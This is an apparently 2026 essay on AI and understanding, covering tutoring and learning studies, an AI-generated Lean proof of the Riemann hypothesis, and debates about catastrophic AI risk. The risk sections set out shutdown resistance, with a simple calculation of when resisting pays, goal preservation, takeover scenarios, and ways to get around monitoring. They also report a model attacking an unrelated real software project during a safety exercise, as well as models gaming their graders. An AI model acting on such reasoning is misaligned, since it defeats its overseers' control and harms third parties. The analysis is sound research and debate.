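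The tutor prevented the harm but did not improve exam results. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested a differently designed AI tutor, which took students through the material step by step and gave feedback on each attempt. They had 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic from the tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time, judging by tests they took without AI. The trial covered only two lessons, and the students took the tests immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

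Relying on AI can also reduce what adults learn at work. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may just have been more curious.

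A much-publicised MIT study of writing is weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing. These weaker connections could simply reflect less effort, although news reports took them as a sign of damage. The poor recall is unsurprising, since people are unlikely to remember sentences they did not write.

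These experiments suggest that the harm depends on what the AI does for the learner. People learn less when it does the part of the task they needed to practise. Most chatbots will do that part on request, and students facing a deadline have a strong reason to ask.

### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians now have correct answers that nobody understands. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read through the 17.4 million lines of Lean code that prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading the code at the speed of ordinary prose would take more than 13 years of eight-hour working days. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a version in ordinary language at 60,000 pages.

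People could still check the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, says they had to establish that the statement in the code matches the hypothesis mathematicians care about, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean's core. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. These checks show that the hypothesis is true without showing why. As the mathematician Kevin Buzzard put it, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

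Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal had objected to this kind of progress two months earlier, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog, they accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, in a passage that Goedecke (2026) quotes in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*. They also warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

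In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay he wrote before the declaration, Tao explains why the number of solved problems used to be a fair measure of new ideas. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which other people then learned, taught and used elsewhere. If a machine can produce a solution without anyone learning the technique, the number of solved problems can rise without any gain in understanding.

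Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that even people outside mathematics who only want answers can't get useful ones without understanding, because they don't know what to ask. An engineer might ask whether a formula always holds when she needs a slightly different one. She is more likely to notice the mistake if she knows why the original formula works.

### Does a proof have to make sense to people?

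The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the declaration. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible and something mathematicians can share. They think a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle people can go through the proof themselves.

The code is a proof under the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) describes Hilbert's version as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows logically from earlier ones. This definition doesn't require anyone to read the proof. But Nesterov adds that mathematicians never wrote their proofs this way.

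De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is the weaker part of their argument. They concede that mathematicians in practice rely on results outside their own expertise. Someone who runs Alpöge's code through Lean relies mainly on a small checking program that people can read, which is probably safer than relying on a colleague. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician released a 940-page draft, written for human readers, in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to have proved the same hypothesis without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the proof failed.

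Their point about intelligibility is much stronger, but it is about what mathematicians want from a proof, and people can know that a theorem is true before they have that. Both sides can agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that people do not yet understand why. Calling the code "not a proof" adds little and could mislead outsiders into thinking the result is in doubt.

### Rewarding the people who explain

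Tao proposes changing what mathematicians get credit for. He divides the work into finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI has greatly sped up the finding and verifying, so he expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. He wants less prestige for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and rewriting. He also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

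Better writing by AI would help only up to a point. Tao observes that people writing up a proof leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. AI can remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and in doing so came to understand how Bourgain thought.

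Others think that understanding can safely come later. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already use the classification of finite simple groups, even though it fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks verified machine proofs will add to their tools in the same way, and that having to interpret them will make people consider what is worth understanding. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but notes that universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published. He says it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what those institutions reward.

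Early signs support the view that explanation can follow a proof. McBurnett reports that within days, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page exposition that three AI systems had written at his direction. Another mathematician produced a 73-page account that lists exactly which steps are taken on trust.

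These documents show that someone can turn the code into text people can read. They don't show whether anyone has understood the proof by reading them, and a fluent exposition could make readers feel they had even if they hadn't. Tao's rule is a good test. If mathematicians can soon lecture on the proof and answer hard questions about it, Nguyen will have been right about this case. Even then, the people explaining the results could fall further behind, since OpenAI alone released hundreds in October.

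### Problems that students still need to solve

Young mathematicians learn partly by working on problems they can't solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started with the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64, whose successive differences are 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next differences are always 6. He found that for any power *n*, the differences after *n* rounds all equal *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

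He didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but he still learned from it. So students can still learn from problems that AI has solved if they try them before looking at the answer. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász similarly argues for protecting people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, rather than keeping problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

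AI may make it harder to keep students trying. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) quotes a student who used to be very motivated but no longer feels like making an effort, because the models can do everything from a prompt. One student's remark is weak evidence of how common this is, and none of the experiments on tutoring measured whether students still wanted to become mathematicians.

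### Relying on a person instead

All of these losses could occur even if the machine did understand. A student who copies from a brilliant classmate learns as little as one who copies from a chatbot, and people overrate their own knowledge even when human scientists are the ones who have the real knowledge. Messeri and Crockett expect that more capable and humanlike AI could make the problem worse, because scientists would trust it more.

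Human experts have the advantage that people can usually ask them to explain their answers. Chatbots increasingly offer this too, and the Harvard trial suggests that it can work well. The larger difference may be that experts are scarce. A teacher has limited hours and will refuse to do a student's homework, whereas a chatbot is available all night and usually does what the student asks. Experts also need successors, so they have a reason to train people to eventually work without them.

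Whether the machine understands affects how much the loss matters. If doctors forgot how to find adenomas but their software found them reliably, patients would be in danger only when it was unavailable. If the software had gaps like those the car wash question exposed in language models, doctors who had lost the skill would be less likely to notice its mistakes. Hospitals could guard against this by having doctors regularly work without the software and recording what they find, which would also give better evidence of whether doctors are losing skill.

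## How do arguments about catastrophic risk differ?

Arguments about catastrophic risk concern what could happen if an AI system is very good at getting results but is working towards the wrong ones. In these arguments, the danger grows as AI improves, whereas several of the harms that critics trace to missing understanding would shrink.

### A robot that only plays chess

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Steve Omohundro (2009) considers what harm a chess-playing robot could do. He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however engineers built the system. He argues that a powerful enough chess robot of this kind would resist attempts to turn it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed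 with playing chess".

Nobody has to program this robot to value its survival. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro writes that people in his audiences have shouted at him about this logic, though his nine-year-old nephew understands it easily.

Some simple arithmetic shows when the logic applies. Suppose the robot can expect to win *N* more games if it keeps running, its owners will switch it off with probability *p*, and stopping them would take up time in which it could have won *c* games. If it does nothing, it can expect (1 − *p*)*N* wins. If it stops them, it can expect *N* − *c*. Resisting is therefore better whenever

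*pN* > *c*.

If the robot expects 10,000 more wins and faces a 1 per cent chance of a shutdown, resisting saves it 100 wins on average, and it loses 20 in the time that takes. But if only the current game counts towards its goal, it loses almost nothing in a shutdown and resisting isn't worth the time. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems whose goals extend well into the future.

### Different goals, similar means

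*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), turned this reasoning into two general claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A brilliant planner's only final goal might therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

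His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims would help with many final goals in many situations. He gives five examples: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Keeping goals unchanged matters most for human control. If a system's goal is to calculate digits of pi and its developers want to give it a different goal, it will predict that the change would lead to fewer digits being calculated, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

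Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources a system tries to use. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the system has no reason to stop if checking has no downside for it and it has no better use for the resources.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the problem lies in what people leave out of their instructions. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his argument. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. If an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extremes. For example, a city might tell a system to divide 100 megawatts between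 a factory and a hospital in the way that maximises the factory's output. If more power always raises that output, the division that maximises it gives the hospital nothing. The city could add a rule that protects the hospital, but it would also have to think of everything else it cares about. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

### From chess engines to the end of the world

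Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, made the best-known recent version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Developers train a system until it performs well, without knowing what most of its weights do. Training for success favours behaviour that leads to success, so a chess engine learns to protect its queen. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such an engine as "wanting" to win, without implying that it has any feelings about winning.

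They expect the goals that emerge to differ from the ones developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet people crave ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up pursuing something strange once it had more options. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if such systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

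The argument has four steps:

1. Developers build a system that can predict and steer events far better than people can.
2. The outcome it steers towards is not the one people want.
3. It gains resources and resists correction, because both help it reach that outcome.
4. People cannot stop it, and they die or permanently lose control.

Orthogonality gives only weak support to the second step. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, criticizes writers for showing that a hostile AI is possible and then suggesting that it is likely. Bostrom's argument shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, but not how often training produces bad ones. Developers also do not choose goals at random.

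Kraus similarly criticizes the comparison with evolution, because nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test a system and change it. He also doubts the last step, because intelligence is not the same as power. Better security could stop an AI from stealing its own weights, and cheaper models could monitor its messages for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a system too weak to kill everyone may not show how a stronger one will behave. Kraus replies that they give little reason to expect such a sharp difference between weaker and stronger systems.

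*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, also rejects the hope that an AI might care about people just enough to spare them. It argues that an AI would have to care about people in precisely the right way, because flourishing people would have to be part of the future it most prefers. This argument assumes an AI powerful enough to search a huge range of possible futures and bring about the one it most prefers. A weaker system with slightly wrong preferences would do less damage and give people more chances to correct it.

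### Does a dangerous machine have to want anything?

Searle rejected the starting point of Bostrom's argument in an October 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations because they are not conscious. In his view, people design them to behave as if they had a psychology, but they have none. If we worry about a machine with malicious motives, he wrote, the malice has to be real: "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real."

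Searle made the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Searle's view, Deep Blue did not literally play chess because it knew nothing, whereas Kasparov knew that he was playing chess and that his queen was in danger.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov, whether or not it was really playing chess. MIRI imagines someone trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight moved by Deep Blue could crush them. That person would care which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player. Bill Hibbard makes a similar point in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014): "The danger of artificial intelligence is in its behavior".

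Software can do serious damage without having motives. According to MIRI, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. The software did not resist correction, so the case illustrates only part of Bostrom's argument.

Bostrom did not assume that a superintelligent machine would be malicious or conscious, so Searle's review refutes a claim that Bostrom did not make. Bostrom's book leaves open whether such a machine would have experiences or true intentionality, and his 2012 paper even allows for a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. Searle also granted that a computer need not be conscious to fly planes or win at chess, but he gave no reason why it would need to be conscious to acquire other computers or prevent a shutdown.

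His claim that people design the behaviour was stronger, since programmers can be held to account for what they write. But nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI writes out what a language model will do. Training produces the model's behaviour, and developers sometimes discover it only later.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised a newer version of the objection after reading Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), he points out that a computer only follows instructions. He thinks that treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism", and that any goal-oriented behaviour is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency. He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it wrongly.

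Fortnow's description does not refute the argument, which requires only that training has directed a system's behaviour towards a goal. His warning about metaphors is still useful, because people who say that a chess engine "wants" to win may assume that it would defend its power supply as it defends its queen. Existing chess engines don't do this, since they can only choose moves. Experiments are needed to find out whether more general training produces systems that pursue the same outcome across many situations, since this cannot be inferred from calling a system an "agent".

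Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view of consciousness to Bostrom's. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, another page on their website, defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. They write that a robot arm works without blood, though a human arm needs it, and that a machine might likewise plan without experiencing anything. They guess that today's AIs are probably not conscious, but say their argument does not depend on this guess.

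Philosophers with opposed views of the mind have shared the concern about catastrophic risk from AI. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett signed a 2023 statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Chalmers thinks no account of how the brain works has yet explained experience, while Dennett thought there was no further mystery to explain.

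### Would poor understanding protect us?

The argument that an AI system could escape human control assumes that the system has a great deal of functional understanding, though not conscious understanding. The system would have to know how computers, companies and people work, and act on that knowledge for a long time while people tried to stop it. A system that recommends walking to the car wash, even though the car has to be there to be washed, might ruin its plan with an equally basic mistake.

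Small error rates add up over a long plan, so recovering from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. If a plan has 200 steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds only about 13 per cent of the time, assuming that mistakes are independent and that any mistake makes the plan fail. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the figure rises to 82 per cent.

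Current systems have some ability to carry out long projects. AI agents worked together for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and METR's longest time horizons had reached 27 hours by November 2026. A computer or a person could check the answers to these tasks, so the systems could find out when they had gone wrong. A plan to escape human control would offer less feedback, and a single failed step might alert the people the system was trying to fool. The results show that poor understanding no longer prevents long projects in general, but not that any system could carry out such an escape.

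Deception also requires a system to represent what someone else believes. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study by Thilo Hagendorff in which larger models such as GPT-4 could work out how to mislead a burglar who asked where to find something. That puzzle is far easier than deceiving an experienced security team for months, and the test with the transparent bag of popcorn showed that models of that period could lose track of a person's beliefs when a scenario changed slightly.

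The jaggedness of AI abilities makes it hard to predict which will arrive first. A system might break into computers expertly and still misjudge how people would react. Computer security is closer to programming than to common sense, and programming is among the skills AI training has improved fastest. People who are reassured when AI systems make silly mistakes on everyday questions may therefore be looking at the wrong skills.

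Uneven ability might lead to clumsy takeover attempts that fail and give people time to respond. Kraus criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for a story in which a fictional AI called Sable takes over the world while governments and companies barely notice the signs. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training. Anthropic's models have since proved it and have not taken over the world, so great mathematical ability is clearly not enough for a takeover. It would be more worrying if systems with that ability also steadily pursued a goal that nobody had given them.

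Poor functional understanding is therefore an obstacle to catastrophe, but one that developers are working hard to remove. Critics who think developers will fail have a reason to dismiss the danger. But they need to show which ability AI systems will continue to lack, and Searle's argument cannot show that.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for existential risk from AI changes the meaning of a word partway through. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together, these seem to imply that superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

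Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A superintelligent system that people could not control would have general intelligence, meaning abilities like ours but much greater, including the ability to reflect on goals and ethics. The intelligence that can go with any goal is instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving a given goal.

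A chess program has instrumental intelligence but is not dangerous, because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity and that people might cut off the supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could reason that far beyond the game would stop there. They imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which can work out that it could win by bribing its opponent and that it cannot win if it is turned off. The usual argument assumes that this system would still never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they call this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

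The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent system could consider whether its goal was good, but argues that it would need a standard to judge by, and its only standard is its present goal. A machine that maximises paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. Usually it would not, so the machine would keep its goal.

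Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy paperclips unless it adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees because this produces more paperclips, so even here it changes its goal only to serve the old one.

Häggström admits that this reasoning could fail, but only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that knew them would act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these conditions. Even if all three held, people might not be safe, since the true morality might not favour human survival. Häggström doubts that all three hold, and concludes that the possibility reduces the risk without removing it. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe within a century at roughly 10 per cent.

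Müller and Cannon are right that a system able to outwit humanity could also think about ethics. Their objection fails when it infers that the system would therefore act well, because people who reason brilliantly about morality can still behave badly. But Häggström's reply fits a machine with one fixed goal better than it fits a language model. Language models have learned from a lot of human moral argument, and what they pursue can vary with the prompt, so reflection might change their aims more easily than he expects, for better or worse.

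The two sides also disagree less in practice than they seem to. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly. They say this is possibly a catastrophic risk and that they may be wrong about the main argument.

### From misreading wishes to ignoring them

People who worry about catastrophe also discuss understanding, usually when they ask whether a machine will do what people mean. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* traces the problem back to DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a command on an old computer. After making a mistake, a programmer could type DWIM, and the computer would guess what they had meant, often correctly.

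In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan show how much people leave unsaid when they ask for something. If you ask a friend for coffee, the friend won't hand you a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, though you never ruled out either. Schneier and Raghavan say no major benchmark measures whether AI systems respect such assumptions. The paired questions about car washes and couches come close to measuring this, and they show that models still miss some unstated assumptions.

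An early fear was that a powerful machine would misread its instructions and do serious harm. Told to make people happy, it might put everyone on a drip of a pleasure-giving drug. But Yudkowsky did not think the machine had to be confused to do this. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant explains that on Yudkowsky's view the AI would fully understand that its programmers had not wanted this. It would do it anyway because its goal was to make people happy as the program defined happiness, not as the programmers meant it.

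In 2023, writers disputed whether language models had made part of this problem easier. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had seen a major difficulty in specifying human values in a form a machine could use to judge how good any outcome was. They stressed that human values are complex, so any short description would leave something out. Yet GPT-4 seemed able to tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person. Barnett thought MIRI should therefore have become more optimistic about this part of the problem.

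Barnett argued that a system might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 would state its judgments when asked. Developers could then use those judgments to train or check other systems. He asked readers not to take his post as claiming that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values.

Soares replied that he could hardly see why this mattered. One of his examples was a question about Alice, who is in labour and needs to get to hospital in a car with a flat tyre. He had never expected an AI to find such questions especially difficult, and said he had told researchers so a year or two before GPT-4 appeared. He thought the difficulty was getting a system to act on good values. Barnett's defenders answered that the change they meant began much earlier, with what MIRI's writers were saying in 2007.

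Part of the disagreement came from two meanings of "human values". GPT-4 had learned a lot about what people say they value when asked. But nobody can check whether it had learned what people would want after long and ideal reflection, because nobody knows what that is.

Barnett was right about everyday requests. A developer no longer has to write down that a machine should get Alice to hospital. But judgments good enough for conversation may not be good enough as a target for optimization. A system that searches hard for whatever those judgments score highest will also find cases they score wrongly. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o overly flattering are a small example.

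### A model that could say an attack was harmful

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap between how a model judges an action and what it does. During an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. The institute reported in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario. When they asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. But telling it within the scenario that the target was real and unrelated did not change how often it attacked.

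This looks like the later worry that a system may know what people would object to and do it anyway. It also counts against the idea that a system able to reflect on ethics will act accordingly, though Müller and Cannon were writing about far more capable systems.

The car wash question suggests another explanation. Like the models that recommended walking, the attacking model may have had the relevant knowledge, in this case that the attack was harmful, but made little use of it during the task. That would be a failure of functional understanding as well as of aims. Simple ignorance is unlikely because extra information about the target did not help, although the model may not have believed that information. Researchers could learn more by asking the model for its judgment immediately before it acts. If the attacks then stopped, the problem would be in how the model applies its knowledge.

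The test ran with some safeguards switched off, and it gives little evidence of how often models behave like this in ordinary use. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute tested them. Their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to situations they treated as real.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported his remarks in "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell..." (November 2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A system that understood its graders better would be better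 at gaming them, so progress in functional understanding does not remove the problem.

The mechanism Christiano describes is plausible, since GPT-4o's flattery seems to have arisen in much the same way. His three-year estimate is a personal judgment about how fast abilities will grow and whether the people in charge will notice in time. His experience makes the estimate worth taking seriously, but no experiment has measured the probability of a takeover.

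### The two kinds of argument compared

A false belief about what AI can do might make either kind of harm more likely. Kempt and Lavie warn that people who picture AI as a parrot may underestimate it, which would leave them more exposed to its risks and weaken the demand for regulation. People who overestimate it may trust a chatbot's advice about their medicines.

A company can help protect itself both from an AI agent that misunderstands its task and from one that skilfully pursues the wrong outcome by limiting what the agent can reach and checking what it has done. But the second agent may also try to get around the checks, so tests of those checks have to include attempts to defeat them. The table shows where the two kinds of argument differ. Its left-hand column covers the critics' typical warnings about misplaced trust, including harms that build up gradually, but not their complaints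 about electricity and corporate power.

| | Arguments from missing understanding | Arguments about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ability they assume | Fluent enough to win trust, but unreliable or without judgment | Good enough at planning to overcome human resistance |
| Part that understanding plays | Its absence causes the harm or makes trust misplaced | The system needs functional understanding, and conscious understanding makes no difference |
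| Cause of harm | People believe the system or give it work that it does badly | The system pursues the wrong outcome effectively and resists correction |
| Evidence | Court records, trials with doctors and other users, and tests with altered questions | Reasoning about goals, models that game their training, and misconduct in tests, but no catastrophe so far |
| Effect of more capable AI | Many mistakes become rarer, though people may rely on the system more | The danger grows unless control improves as well |
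| Main remedies | Trials with real users, independent checks, and people who answer for the result | Better ways to shape and test what systems aim at, monitoring, limits on their access, and slower development or none |

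## Does attention to one kind of danger crowd out the other?

Critics of today's systems and people who fear catastrophe want the attention of the same voters, journalists and legislators. Some on each side say the other is making the public less safe.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the rapid growth of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for AI output, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds" because they thought such language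 leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame machines for what companies have done.

Bender renewed her criticism after the American elections of November 2026. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna say that voters rejected AI's promoters and new data centres. They accuse leading Democrats of responding by moving closer to the technology industry and to "grifters" in "AI safety". KIRO 7 reported her related worry that the money flowing into AI companies could buy influence over officials and steer regulation towards hypothetical dangers.

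Kempt and Lavie make the opposite charge, that calling AI a parrot makes the public complacent. They argue that a language model's speech can be as good as a person's even if the model produces it in a completely different way. But they offer no evidence that the metaphor has weakened anyone's support for regulation, and Bender and Gebru want extensive regulation. The effect may be narrower. Someone who thinks a model only repeats phrases could still support rules on data centres, but would see little reason to test whether it can break into computers.

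### What headlines do to people's worries

The effect on public opinion is the easiest part of the distraction charge to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines and short opening texts about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then judged what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

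The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms, by 0.18 points. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

One result did suggest crowding out. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. The better reason to discount it is that they tried again with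 4,800 new people and found no fall.

The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but legislators have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited budgets. A committee could spend a month on biological weapons even if its members remained just as worried about biased hiring software. Freire and colleagues point out that the findings don't establish what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The findings also can't show whether companies use talk of extinction in their lobbying.

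Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, campaigners who fear catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

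### Do the companies benefit?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the charge about money and politics as a claim that talk of extinction has four effects: it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

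Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives already had influence because their companies were rich. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge that attention to one kind of danger crowds out the other is largely unsupported. They accept that there are some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to keep a system under human control.

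One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but the evidence is weak. Laws on deepfakes show that politicians did not forget present harms, but they don't show how many more such laws would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would track committee hearings and foundation grants over several years to see whether one subject grew at the other's expense.

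The California veto also complicates the idea that talk of catastrophe benefits the companies, because Newsom said the bill could burden them. A company can benefit when investors hear that its product is dangerously powerful, and still oppose the rules such a product would seem to need.

### Resilience or restriction

The two concerns compete more directly when they call for different laws. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that people who see AI as a tool tend to want rules like those for cars or medical devices, while people who see it as an agent that might go rogue want limits on the computing power used to train it. The second group may also want developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, which requires tests for dangerous abilities.

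The best-known case for treating AI as a tool is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They still warn of mass job losses in some occupations, surveillance and damage to democracy, and consider these dangers more important than a machine takeover.

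They call a takeover "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

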